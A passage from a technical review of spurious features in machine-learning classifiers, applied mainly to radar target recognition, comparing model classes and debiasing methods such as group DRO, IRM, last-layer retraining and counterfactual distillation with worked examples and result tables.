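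LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR data show a weakness of trees. Neither of the two core numbers alone removes any uncertainty about the label. If the spurious third number has 5 per cent exceptions, it removes 0.71 bits, so the tree splits on it first. Within each branch, each core number alone is still no more informative than the noise, so the tree has no basis for choosing it. Their network also came to rely on the third number, but because of how fast its weights grew. A linear model cannot represent the XOR rule.

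*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports that neural networks did worse than trees on tabular data, in which each example is a row of separate measurements, partly because uninformative columns hurt the networks more. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the linear classifier used such columns to memorise the exceptions. The 2022 comparison did not test the models under distribution shift, so it can't show that trees rely less on spurious features.

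For radar, the effect of switching from a network to a tree depends largely on what the columns contain. If one column holds the average brightness of the clutter, a tree can use it in a single split, while the vehicle's outline may be spread over hundreds of pixels. The switch may therefore make it easier to classify by the ground than by the vehicle.

### Comparisons under distribution shift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, finance, education and public policy. In each task, the test data came from a different population than the training data, such as other schools or another region. The methods included three kinds of boosted trees, a *multilayer perceptron* (a plain neural network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer) and several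 networks designed for tables.

No method consistently beat the boosted trees and the plain network. Methods that were more accurate on the original population also tended to be more accurate on the new one, with a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and methods. The task mattered much more than the method. A well-tuned boosted tree lost 1.25 percentage points of accuracy when predicting incomes in a new region, but 34.5 points when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer the next question correctly.

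These results suggest that changing the model class would help little, but they don't measure reliance on spurious features. The proportion of positive labels and the relation between inputs and labels both changed between populations, and either change can reduce accuracy without any spurious feature. Gardner and colleagues also chose only tasks on which strong, tuned baseline models had shown a gap, which would have excluded any task those models handled well. The comparison contains no linear models and no sensor data. *TabFSBench* (2025), a later benchmark, still described trees and deep networks as untested under shifts in their input features.

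There seems to be no published comparison of trees, linear models and networks on sensor data that isolates a spurious feature. The chronological gas-sensor test described earlier comes fairly close. Its six methods scored almost equally on a random split but very differently on later recordings, although spurious features may explain only part of the later differences.

In the Rubber Ruler Test, which did isolate spurious information, R² fell by about the same amount for the neural network, the random forest and XGBoost.

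### Models that ignore position

A model cannot rely on a property that its structure discards. Murali and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd. In the training images, every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. In the test images, the patch appears at random.

A multilayer perceptron has a separate weight for each pixel, so it can learn that a white left corner means "even". A *Deep Sets* model cuts the image into pieces p₁, …, p_n, processes each in the same way, and adds up the results:

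f(x) = ρ( φ(p₁) + φ(p₂) + … + φ(p_n) )

Here φ is the function applied to each piece, and ρ turns the sum into a prediction. If both corners are otherwise black and the patch fills exactly one piece, moving it from left to right swaps two pieces. The order of the terms does not affect the sum, so the prediction stays the same and the spurious patch does not harm the Deep Sets model, although it does harm the perceptron.

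The protection is narrow, because the Deep Sets model could still use the shade of the patch if even digits had a white one and odd digits a grey one. The model also discards any legitimate information in the arrangement of the pieces, such as how the strokes of a digit fit together. In a radar image, the arrangement of bright points probably helps to identify a vehicle, while the texture of the grass is much the same everywhere. A model that ignored position might therefore lose part of the core feature and keep the spurious one.

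### Perceptrons, convolutional networks and transformers

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) compared three common kinds of image network in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*. They tested multilayer perceptrons, *convolutional networks*, which slide small filters across the image, and *vision transformers*, which divide the image into pieces and combine information from all of them. Most vision transformers add a *positional encoding*, a signal that marks where each piece came from.

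The team put a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in every training image, and its position always indicated the class. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, names the four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The team tested each network on images with and without the patch and measured its reliance on the patch by the difference in accuracy.

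All three kinds of network were almost perfect on images with the patch and much worse on images without it. The difference was largest for vision transformers with positional encodings, smaller for perceptrons and smallest for convolutional networks. Suhail and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only in charts. They also reconstructed typical training images from each trained network. The convolutional networks' reconstructions kept some features of the real objects, while the transformers' contained almost nothing but the patch.

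The paper's results section and abstract conflict on transformers without positional encodings. In the results, they did much better than those with encodings and came close to convolutional networks, as the Deep Sets example would suggest. But according to the abstract, these transformers in particular ignored the real features almost completely. The abstract may refer to the team's tests of shortcuts based on a region's brightness, which a model can use without knowing the region's position.

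The difference in accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance because it also depends on how good a network is at the task. Suppose a perceptron trained without patches would get 60 per cent of plain photographs right. If the same perceptron, trained with patches, gets every patched photograph right, the difference will be at least 40 points, even if it has learned as much about the objects as it can. A better measure would be how much training with patches lowers each network's accuracy on plain images. The ranking is probably still right, since it was similar on all four datasets, including digits that all three kinds of network can classify well.

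Higher learning rates also increased the difference. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite, but these training images contained no exceptions for a high rate to amplify. Longer training increased reliance on the patch, so higher rates may have had the same effect as training for longer.

Networks of the same general kind can also differ in how much they rely on spurious features. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) trained two transformers on photographs in which every class had its own colour tint. One was DeiT, a standard design, and the other processed only selected pieces of each image. The selective transformer did better on untinted photographs, especially when it could process more pieces. The tint covered the whole image, so ignoring position would not have removed it.

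### The same weak classes in 89 models

Wang and colleagues used ImageNet photographs as evidence for their claim about data. For each class, they took the neurons in one network that contributed most and had people judge whether each neuron responded to the object or to something that merely accompanied it. Unlike the neuron spurious score, this method does not require anyone to outline a suspect feature first. They found 630 spurious neuron-class pairs, in 357 of the 1,000 classes.

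The team then ranked the photographs in each class by how strongly these neurons responded. For otters, the top photographs show water and the bottom ones show otters on land. The *spurious gap* of a class is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation photographs minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked.

All 89 models did worse on the lowest-ranked photographs, by 10 to 30 points on average. The models also tended to have large gaps in the same classes. For a typical pair of models, the correlation between their gaps across classes was 0.69. The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models.

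Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models trained on the same data learn the same biases. But a correlation measures whether the models' gaps follow the same pattern across classes, regardless of their size. If one model has gaps of 5, 10 and 15 points in three classes and another has gaps of 10, 20 and 30, their correlation is perfect, although the second relies on the spurious features twice as much. The overall gaps of 10 to 30 points are consistent with such differences.

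The variance ratio also exaggerates the role of the data. Each class's gap is measured on only 20 photographs, the same ones for every model, so one unusually difficult photograph can change that gap by 10 points for every model that fails on it. Each model's overall gap is an average over 357 classes, so the effects of individual photographs largely cancel out.

Some classes also had negative gaps for reasons largely unrelated to missing cues. On average, the models were 54 points less accurate on pictures of car wheels when the rest of the car was prominent. They may have correctly recognised a car in pictures labelled "car wheel". Among the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80 per cent of the highest-ranked photographs contained several objects.

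The study therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in its abstract: the training data largely determine which features a classifier can rely on, and the model class influences how strongly the classifier relies on them.

### Accuracy, size and pretraining

A more accurate model may have learned more about the object, the background or both. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separated these possibilities using ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. The researchers cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from the same class or from a random class. As in the swap test for radar, the difference in accuracy between the two edited sets mainly measures the effect of the background.

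Some of the networks had been *pretrained* on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team trained the others on the nine classes alone.

| Training data | Original images | Background alone | Same-class background | Random background | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| 1,000 classes | 95.6% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| 1,000 classes (ResNet-50) | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
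| 1,000 classes | 95.8% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| 1,000 classes | 96.8% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
| Nine classes | 86.7% | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
| Nine classes | 95.7% | 43.6% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 |
| Nine classes (ResNet-50) | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Nine classes | 97.2% | 45.1% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |
| Nine classes | 97.6% | 45.7% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |

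In both groups, the more accurate networks generally recognised more from the background alone, yet lost less accuracy when the background changed. These results are compatible because a network that recognises objects better can classify by the object when the background suggests a different class, even if it can also classify from backgrounds alone. The most accurate networks still lost 8 to 13 points. When the team searched for the most damaging background for each object, they found one that changed the prediction to the background's class for 87.5 per cent of the objects.

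This result doesn't necessarily apply to MSTAR, where the most accurate network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, also had the largest clutter share. When the clutter in a test set matches the vehicle, a network can score higher by using clutter more, while in a varied collection of photographs, more of the improvement may come from the objects.

Training on all 1,000 classes reduced ResNet-50's loss from 14.3 to 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes explained this, since two breeds of dog often share a background and a network might have to look at the object to tell them apart. Splitting the nine classes into 144 reduced the loss by only 2.3 points, and changing the amount of data for the same classes had almost no effect. They suggested that training on images from other classes might be the cause, but left the question open.

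Pretraining doesn't remove the problem, and ConvNeXt-Tiny was pretrained on photographs. *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus* (Szandała and Maciejewski, 2021) examined VGG-11, another network pretrained on ImageNet. Heat maps suggested that it recognised one species of garden spider mainly by the web. When the researchers pasted a deer's head onto a web, the network classified the result as a garden spider, although it had classified both original pictures correctly. This test used a single image, but it confirms what the heat maps suggested.

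They also retrained a pretrained ResNet-50 on nine classes with about 500 images each. On pictures of snowboards, only 28 per cent of the heat map fell on the snowboard, and the network seemed to use the sky. Its 82 per cent accuracy on snowboards did not reveal this. A pretrained network can evidently learn a new spurious feature when it is retrained on a small dataset, and engineers often train classifiers for sensor images this way.

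Larger pretrained models have the same kind of weakness. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that ImageNet models associate a watermark with the "carton" class. Adding a transparent watermark to the test photographs lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. Large *foundation models*, which are trained on very broad data, also relied on the watermark.

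Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about CLIP, a model trained on many more images than ImageNet contains. In their introduction, they list it among the most biased models, but in their results section, they describe it as exceptionally robust for its accuracy. The second description agrees with the earlier research they cite. CLIP differs from the other models in its training data as well as its design and training method, so its robustness can't be attributed to the model class alone.

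## Whether constraints on training reduce reliance

Changing the optimiser or the model class changes how training reaches a low loss, but the loss still does not distinguish between the vehicle and the ground. A *constraint* is any restriction that engineers add to ordinary training, whether on the inputs, the example weights, the loss or the permitted functions. Some constraints greatly reduce reliance on a spurious feature, but they generally need information that the labels do not contain.

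### Why the labels are not enough

Suppose a training set has two measurements per image, each +1 or −1. One describes the vehicle and the other the ground, and both match the label in every image. The two columns are identical, so swapping them leaves the data unchanged, and a training method produces the same classifier either way. But the swap moves the vehicle measurement from the first column to the second, so no method can rely only on the vehicle in both cases.

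Even when some images break the pattern, the training data do not show which feature is spurious. In the earlier example, the background matches the label in 95 per cent of images and the radar signature in 90 per cent. In another collection, these figures could be reversed, and without column names the two collections would look the same. A method that always ignored the better predictor would fix the first classifier but make the second rely on the background.

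Real features also differ in brightness, size and complexity, and a method can use these differences to choose between them, but this relies on a guess about what spurious features look like. In the experiments with an extra lit pixel, SGD's bias toward strong features helped when the pixel was faint and hurt when it was bright.

Someone who knows how the classifier will be used has to supply the missing information. The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most demanding.

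| Method | What engineers must supply | Can it work without exceptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal regulariser for radar | Nothing extra | No |
| Extra weight for a first model's errors | Nothing extra | No |
| Invariant risk minimisation, adversarial training | The site or sensor of each recording | No |
| Removing the feature from the input | Where the feature is, in training and in use | Yes |
| Group weights, group DRO, last-layer retraining | The group of each image used | No |
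| Gradient penalty on marked regions | An outline of the suspect region in each training image | Yes |
| Projection or penalty along a concept direction | Images of one class with and without the feature | Only if one class has both |
| Counterfactual distillation | An expert's verdict on edited images | Yes |

### Methods that use only the labels

Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, propose a constraint that engineers can add to any radar network. A second network receives the same image and outputs a weight for each feature that the main network extracts. The total loss is

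L = L_ce + λ · Σ_t L_cr(t)

where L_ce is the ordinary loss, each L_cr(t) is the loss after one set of features has been multiplied by its weights, and λ sets the balance. The team intends the second network to give large weights to features of the vehicle and small ones to features of the background. Nothing in the formula ensures this. Both terms fall when the classifier gets the label right, so if the grass helps to identify a vehicle, training can give the grass large weights too.

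The accuracies on MSTAR did improve.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network, standard test | 91.5% | 95.6% |
| VGG16, standard test | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| ResNet18, standard test | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| A-ConvNet, standard test | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| VGG16, radar pointing down at 30 degrees | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| VGG16, other versions of the T-72 tank | 90.9% | 94.0% |

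These gains are not evidence that the networks relied less on the background. Dong and colleagues tested only on MSTAR's own images and never replaced or altered the ground in them. A network that used the clutter more effectively could also have scored higher on the standard test. The second network is itself a VGG16, so some of the gain may come from the combined model's larger size. Peng and colleagues provide much better evidence that a constraint can work on radar, because they tested their retrained networks with altered clutter.

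Another approach uses a classifier's mistakes to guess which images are exceptions. Delzer and Bender describe one version, Just Train Twice, in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. This method trains an ordinary classifier, then trains a second one with extra weight on the training images the first got wrong.

Giving more weight to the first classifier's mistakes works well when the background is right 95 per cent of the time and the signature 90 per cent. The best ordinary classifier always follows the background, so its mistakes are the 5 per cent of images with a misleading background. Giving them 19 times the weight makes the background useless as a clue. But if a better radar makes the signature right 97 per cent of the time, the ordinary classifier follows the signature, and its mistakes are the 3 per cent of images with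 a misleading signature. Giving those about 32 times the weight makes the signature useless, and the second classifier relies entirely on the background.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* argues that methods meant to avoid the need for group information still depend on it to reach their best results, and that they assume every group appears in the training data. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* concludes that guessing the groups and then requiring the classifier to behave consistently across them does not reliably prevent reliance on spurious features. In tests on artificial data, *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) found that methods that guess the groups had difficulty with subtle spurious features.

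### Methods that use the site or sensor

Engineers usually know where and with which instrument they made each recording, even when they suspect no particular feature. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses these records to favour features that have the same relation to the label everywhere. Its practical version minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

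where R_e(f) is the classifier's average loss at site *e*, and *w* is a number that multiplies all its scores. The derivative is zero when neither enlarging nor shrinking the scores would lower the loss at that site.

For example, suppose the background matches the vehicle in 95 per cent of images at one site and 75 per cent at another. The best weight for a classifier that uses only the background is 2.94 at the first site and 1.10 at the second. No single weight is best at both sites, so the classifier incurs a penalty. If the signature is right 90 per cent of the time at both sites, a classifier that uses only the signature has a best weight of 2.20 at both and incurs no penalty.

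IRM fails if the background is equally misleading at every site. With 95 per cent agreement at both sites, the best weight is 2.94 at both and the penalty disappears. IRM can also discourage use of the core feature. If a better radar makes the signature right 97 per cent of the time at one site and 85 per cent at the other, the signature's best weights are 3.48 and 1.73, and using the signature incurs a penalty. Large networks pose a third problem, because a network that classifies every training image correctly and with great confidence has a loss and derivative close to zero at every site, whichever feature it uses.

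*Adversarial training* tries to remove information about the site or sensor from the network's internal features. A small extra network, the discriminator, learns to identify the sensor from those features. Each training step then changes the main network's weights θ to improve the classification and make the discriminator's task harder:

θ ← θ − η · (∂L_label/∂θ − λ · ∂L_site/∂θ)

Pan and colleagues tested this on radio fingerprints, with the receiver as the sensor. They also developed an extended method, DRIFT, which splits the network's features into two halves. It trains one half to identify the transmitter and the other to identify the receiver. It also applies adversarial training to the transmitter half and adds a loss that pushes the halves apart. The table gives accuracy on receivers absent from training, for six choices of training receivers.

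| Receivers used in training | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 63.3% | 68.7% |
| 2 (another pair) | 64.6% | 62.9% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 68.1% | 58.7% | 73.5% |
| 3 (another set) | 72.4% | 63.8% | 75.5% |
| 4 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 71.3% |
| 4 (another set) | 69.6% | 65.3% | 76.6% |

Plain adversarial training did worse than ordinary training in five of the six cases, possibly because flaws in transmitters and receivers distort the signal in similar ways, so removing one may damage the other. DRIFT did better than ordinary training in all six, by 1 to 9 points. However, the loss that separates its two halves only rewards distance, which is a weak guarantee that they contain different information. If one half were the other with its signs reversed, the two could be far apart and still contain the same information.

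Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for their approach. If the relation between a transmitter's flaws and its identity is the same everywhere, then

error on a new receiver ≤ average error on the training receivers + γ + ε

Here ε is the largest difference between any two training receivers, and γ is the difference between the new receiver and the closest mixture of the training receivers. Adversarial training can reduce ε, but engineers cannot measure γ before they have the new receiver. If the new receiver is unlike all the training receivers, the bound guarantees very little.

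Adversarial training also needs every class to appear at every site. Suppose an engineer recorded 95 per cent of the tanks on a gravel lot and 95 per cent of the trucks on grass. Even if a network relied only on a perfect outline of the vehicle, the discriminator could use that outline to predict the site correctly 95 per cent of the time. Training would then reduce the network's reliance on the outline as well as on the ground. This problem did not arise in the WiFi data that Pan and colleagues used, because all the receivers recorded the same transmitters.

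Ma and colleagues instead record each radio device with at least two receivers and train the network to produce similar internal features for the matched recordings. They also add simulated echoes to train the network on more kinds of channel, but they acknowledge that a simulation cannot cover every channel that will occur in use.

### Removing the feature from the input

If engineers know where the spurious feature is, they can remove it. For an image *x*, they multiply each pixel by a mask *M* that is 1 on the vehicle and 0 elsewhere:

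x′ = M ⊙ x

Developers must apply masking in both training and use. Unlike reweighting, it can work even if every tank in the collection stood on gravel, because the classifier never receives data from the gravel.

MSTAR images are 128 by 128 pixels, and the vehicles in them are about 40 pixels across. Dong and colleagues cropped each image to a central square with sides of 40, 64, 88 or 128 pixels, and compared the accuracy of two networks. Accuracy fell as the square grew. This is slightly surprising, because the background in MSTAR helps to identify the vehicle, but a larger background may also have given the networks more irrelevant detail to fit.

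A fixed square works only when engineers know the target's size and position. Dong and colleagues point out that non-cooperative targets, such as an adversary's vehicles, have irregular shapes and no standard size, and that software that traces the target may remove parts of it. Masking can also create a new spurious feature. The SARbake outlines for MSTAR come from three-dimensional models of the known vehicles, so a classifier could identify a vehicle from the shape of its mask. Engineers would have no such outline for an unidentified vehicle in the field.

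For data in columns, the equivalent is to delete a variable, but other variables may replace it. Suppose engineers delete a column that describes the ground and keep one for image brightness, which depends only on the ground and matches it in 98 per cent of images. If the ground matches the label in 95 per cent, brightness still matches the label in

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2 per cent

of them. That is still better than the signature's 90 per cent, so the classifier will follow the brightness. Deletion can also discard useful information, as it did in the Rubber Ruler Test, where replacing values with ranks worked better than deleting the affected measurements.

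Radio engineers can try to cancel the channel (the room's effect on the signal), since they can't mask it. Ma and colleagues describe one method, which divides each column of a spectrogram (a chart of a signal's frequencies over time) by the next. The room's effect is nearly the same in two neighbouring columns, so it cancels. Any part of the transmitter's distortion that stays constant between the columns also cancels, so this method can cause the loss of hardware flaws that Ma and colleagues warn about.

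Pan and colleagues guarded against this. They had to correct the signal's frequency offset, which comes partly from small errors in the transmitter's oscillator, before they could estimate and remove the channel's effect. Afterwards they restored the offset because it helps identify the transmitter.

### Giving exceptions more weight

Engineers who know each image's group can weight the images differently in training without changing the inputs. In the earlier example, the background predicts the correct label in 95 per cent of images and the wrong one in 5 per cent, so each exception needs 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the weight of each other image for the two groups to count equally.

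| Background | Signature | Share of images | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | 45% |
| Right | Wrong | 9.5% | 5% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.5% | 45% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | 5% |

The background now agrees with the label in half of the weighted data, so its log-odds are ln 1 = 0. The signature still agrees with the label in 90 per cent, so its log-odds remain 2.20. The best classifier therefore ignores the background and is 90 per cent accurate in every group. On data like the training set, accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent.

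Weighting also makes the results less stable. If *w* is the weight of each image, estimates from the weighted set are about as stable as estimates from (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted images. For 1,000 images, including 50 exceptions with weight 19 and 950 others with weight 1, this is 1,900²/19,000 = 190. A collection of 100 images with five exceptions, weighted the same way, would be equivalent to only 19, and a single unusual exception could change the classifier substantially. Weighting cannot help if there are no exceptions.

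Large networks present another difficulty. When a network is confident and correct, the loss is approximately e^(−m), where *m* is the margin. Multiplying it by 19 gives

19 · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 2.94))

so the extra weight has the same effect as subtracting 2.94 from the margin. As training continues and the margins keep growing, that difference becomes negligible. The network can then keep relying on the ground and memorise the exceptions, as in the maximum-margin argument. Engineers have to prevent this by ending training early or using strong weight decay.

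*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) adjusts the weights automatically. It aims to minimise the loss of the worst group, the L_wg defined at the beginning. The usual algorithm gives each group *g* a weight q_g and repeats two steps:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q · L_g), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

θ ← θ − η · ∂(Σ_g q_g · L_g)/∂θ

Here L_g is the group's average loss and η_q controls how fast the weights change. In the worked example, group DRO should arrive at the same classifier as the 19-to-1 weighting, without anyone having to calculate that ratio. This is because any reliance on the background would raise the loss of the exceptions above 0.325, which is the loss in every group when the classifier uses only the signature.

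Group DRO faces the same risk of memorisation. As Delzer and Bender explain, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues countered it with strong weight decay and early stopping. They also added *C*/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and *C* is a setting. With 392 images in a common group and eight in a rare one, the added term is seven times as large for the rare group.

Correcting for one spurious feature can increase reliance on another, the danger that gives *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* its title. In the same example, suppose that the day of recording also matches the label, independently, in 92 per cent of images (log-odds 2.44). Before any correction, the best classifier correctly classifies about 85.5 per cent of the images with a misleading day, namely those in which the ground and the signature both match the label. After the engineers balance the groups by ground,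 only the day and the signature remain useful. The day always outweighs the signature, so the new classifier gets every image with a misleading day wrong.

Group-based training also requires someone to label the groups. Delzer and Bender tried to recover the labels by clustering heat maps, a method proposed by Lapuschkin and colleagues, and obtained usable labels for five of their nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand. In one dataset of faces, only 20 per cent of the images assigned to a rare group belonged there. In a set of tissue images, the clusters separated images by whether they had a black bar, not by hospital. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* found that group-based training is sensitive to even a small share of wrong labels.

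### Retraining the last layer

A network may recognise the vehicle internally but give that information too little weight in its final decision. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports that this is common. If φ(x) stands for the features that enter the last layer, the network's scores are

f(x) = W · φ(x)

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) keeps φ fixed and retrains only *W*, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This takes far less computation than training the whole network, and the paper reports that it can match or outperform more complicated methods. The earlier results from Vasudeva and colleagues support this, since retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on the stacked pictures by about 70 points.

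The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. If the smallest of four groups has eight images, the balanced set has only 32. The last layer of a ResNet-18 receives 512 features, so many values of *W* will classify all 32 images perfectly, including values that rely on the background. DFR also works best on images that the network has not trained on. If the network has memorised the 32 images, their loss is already close to zero and retraining hardly changes anything.

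### Penalising the wrong reasons

Instead of removing the background, engineers can train the network not to respond to it. Right for the Right Reasons, a method from 2017, adds a penalty for sensitivity in regions that an expert has marked as irrelevant. In simplified form,

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · Σ_i (M_i · ∂f/∂x_i)²

where M_i is 1 if pixel *i* lies in a marked region and 0 otherwise. Engineers need the outlines only for training, which is an advantage over masking. Each training step costs more, because the computer has to calculate how the penalty itself changes with the weights.

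The gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. Let *s* be +1 for grass and −1 for gravel, and suppose the network's score includes the term tanh(10s). At either value of *s*, the gradient of this term is less than a ten-millionth, so the penalty is almost zero. But replacing grass with gravel changes the score by 2. A network could therefore have a low penalty and still fail the swap test. An outline also helps little when the spurious feature covers the vehicle too, as a difference in brightness between two radars would.

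Another version, RR-ClArC, needs no outlines. It describes the suspect feature as a direction in the network's internal activations *a*. If *q* is 1 for images with the feature and 0 for images without it, the direction is

v = Cov(a, q) / Var(q)

which is simply the average activation with the feature minus the average without it. Engineers should calculate it from images of a single class. If they used all the images, the difference would also include the difference between tanks and trucks. RR-ClArC then penalises the squared sensitivity along that direction, (∇_a f · v)².

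P-ClArC uses the same direction but removes it. With *v* rescaled to length 1 and *z* the average activation of images without the feature, it replaces *a* with

a′ = a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

so every image has the same value along *v*. This harms the classifier if the core feature lies partly in the same direction. For example, if the network represents the vehicle at an angle of 30 degrees to the ground, the projection removes all but half of the vehicle's contribution.

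### An expert's verdict on edited images

When no suitable exceptions exist, engineers can create some. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) uses a classifier and a generative model to edit each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction. If the classifier now labels the image "truck" but an expert still sees a tank, the edit has probably changed something irrelevant, such as the ground. The engineers add that image to the training set with the label "tank" and retrain the classifier.

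This procedure tends to create the rare combinations that the original data lack, and it needs no group labels. Sidney Bender and colleagues reported in 2023 that it worked even when the spurious feature matched the label perfectly. The procedure requires an expert who can judge the images and a generative model that produces realistic ones. An analyst might be able to confirm that an edited photograph still shows a tank, but would find that much harder with an edited radar image.

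### A comparison with eight images per group

Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods under deliberately difficult conditions. They used five image collections and made two versions of the first four. In the symmetric version, 98 per cent of each class followed the spurious pattern, and in the asymmetric version only one class did. Each version had 800 training images, with eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images for choosing the settings, with two in each. The fifth collection, Follicles, is a real medical dataset of 1,507 images with a less extreme imbalance.

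The team first trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset in the ordinary way and then tried to correct it. They gave the true group labels to the methods that need them. Each cell of the table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies, then the worst group's accuracy, both in per cent.

| Dataset (spurious feature) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
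| Squares, symmetric | 51 / 2 | 52 / 5 | 61 / 50 | 79 / 37 | 80 / 54 | 95 / 88 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68 / 12 | 74 / 50 | 77 / 59 | 85 / 63 | 92 / 81 | 92 / 78 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric (watermark) | 51 / 7 | 58 / 34 | 56 / 5 | 66 / 28 | 69 / 33 | 80 / 51 |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 59 / 1 | 58 / 2 | 64 / 43 | 66 / 14 | 81 / 65 | 87 / 84 |
| Blond hair, symmetric (gender) | 73 / 38 | 73 / 36 | 73 / 39 | 74 / 39 | 75 / 56 | 79 / 52 |
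| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76 / 41 | 77 / 42 | 77 / 43 | 77 / 56 | 79 / 66 | 87 / 68 |
| Cancer in tissue, symmetric (hospital's colour) | 55 / 9 | 63 / 23 | 73 / 54 | 72 / 63 | 81 / 69 | 79 / 46 |
| Cancer in tissue, asymmetric | 75 / 42 | 82 / 61 | 81 / 76 | 82 / 65 | 75 / 55 | 75 / 36 |
| Follicles (size) | 73 / 48 | 83 / 71 | 79 / 67 | 77 / 67 | 80 / 67 | 84 / 67 |
| Mean of the nine | 65 / 22 | 69 / 36 | 71 / 48 | 75 / 48 | 79 / 61 | 84 / 63 |

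Every method helped on average. CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but on the asymmetric tissue images it did not improve average group accuracy and lowered the worst group's accuracy. DFR helped least when it had eight images per group and came second on Follicles, where it had 93 per group.

The study's design partly explains the ranking. The expert in CFKD was a network trained on a balanced version of each dataset, rather than a person, so CFKD received information from many exceptions that the other methods never had. DFR had to reuse images from the original network's training, although its inventors recommend new ones. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of them correctly. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct a finished one. Bender, one of the study's two authors, was also the first author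 of the paper that introduced CFKD.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the team trained only one original network per dataset. In the heat-map experiment, the recovered group labels for the squares were almost identical to the true labels, but switching between the two sets still changed RR-ClArC's average group accuracy from 80 to 87 per cent on the symmetric version and P-ClArC's from 85 to 76 per cent on the asymmetric version.

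Much of this variation came from the choice of settings. If a rare group has only two validation images, a classifier that gets half of that group right will classify both correctly one time in four. If engineers try 40 settings that all give such a classifier, about ten will look perfect on that group. RR-ClArC has many settings, including a penalty strength that the team varied between 0.1 and 10 million, so there are more chances for one to score well by luck. Group DRO has few settings, which probably made its results steadier.

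Delzer and Bender cite several independent benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the special methods. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* tested methods on a more realistic set of animal photographs with two spurious features and found that they were not very effective at finding the groups or reducing reliance on the spurious features.

Radar collections such as MSTAR are harder still for the group-based methods, because many vehicle types appear on only one background, which leaves groups that group DRO and DFR need empty. Engineers can fill these groups by recording the vehicles elsewhere or, more cheaply, by pasting them onto other clutter, as in the swap test. If they train on pasted images, they should test on clutter absent from the training set and on at least some unedited recordings from a new site, since the network might have learned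 to use traces of the editing.

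## How a spurious feature reaches a decision

A classifier produces a score, which people or software turn into an action. They may compare it with a threshold, let the classifier withhold an answer, combine it with the outputs of other models, or pass it to a person for review. Each step can stop an error caused by a spurious feature, but sometimes a step only makes the error harder to notice.

### Thresholds

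Suppose a unit acts whenever a vehicle's probability of being a tank is high enough. A correct action is worth 1 point and a mistaken one costs 99. With *p* for the probability, the average value of acting is

p − 99(1 − p)

which is positive when *p* is above 0.99.

In the earlier example, the background matches the label in 95 per cent of the training images and the radar signature in 90 per cent. When both indicate a tank, the classifier gives "tank" a probability of 0.994, so the unit acts. On data like the training data, the unit gains 0.42 points per action on average. Where the background is unrelated to the vehicle, only 90 per cent of these "tank" labels are correct, and the unit loses an average of 9 points per action. The threshold was right for the training data, but the probability of 0.994 is too high here.

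A threshold also hides the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. An operator who sees only the word "tank" cannot tell that the same vehicle would have scored 0.321 on grass.

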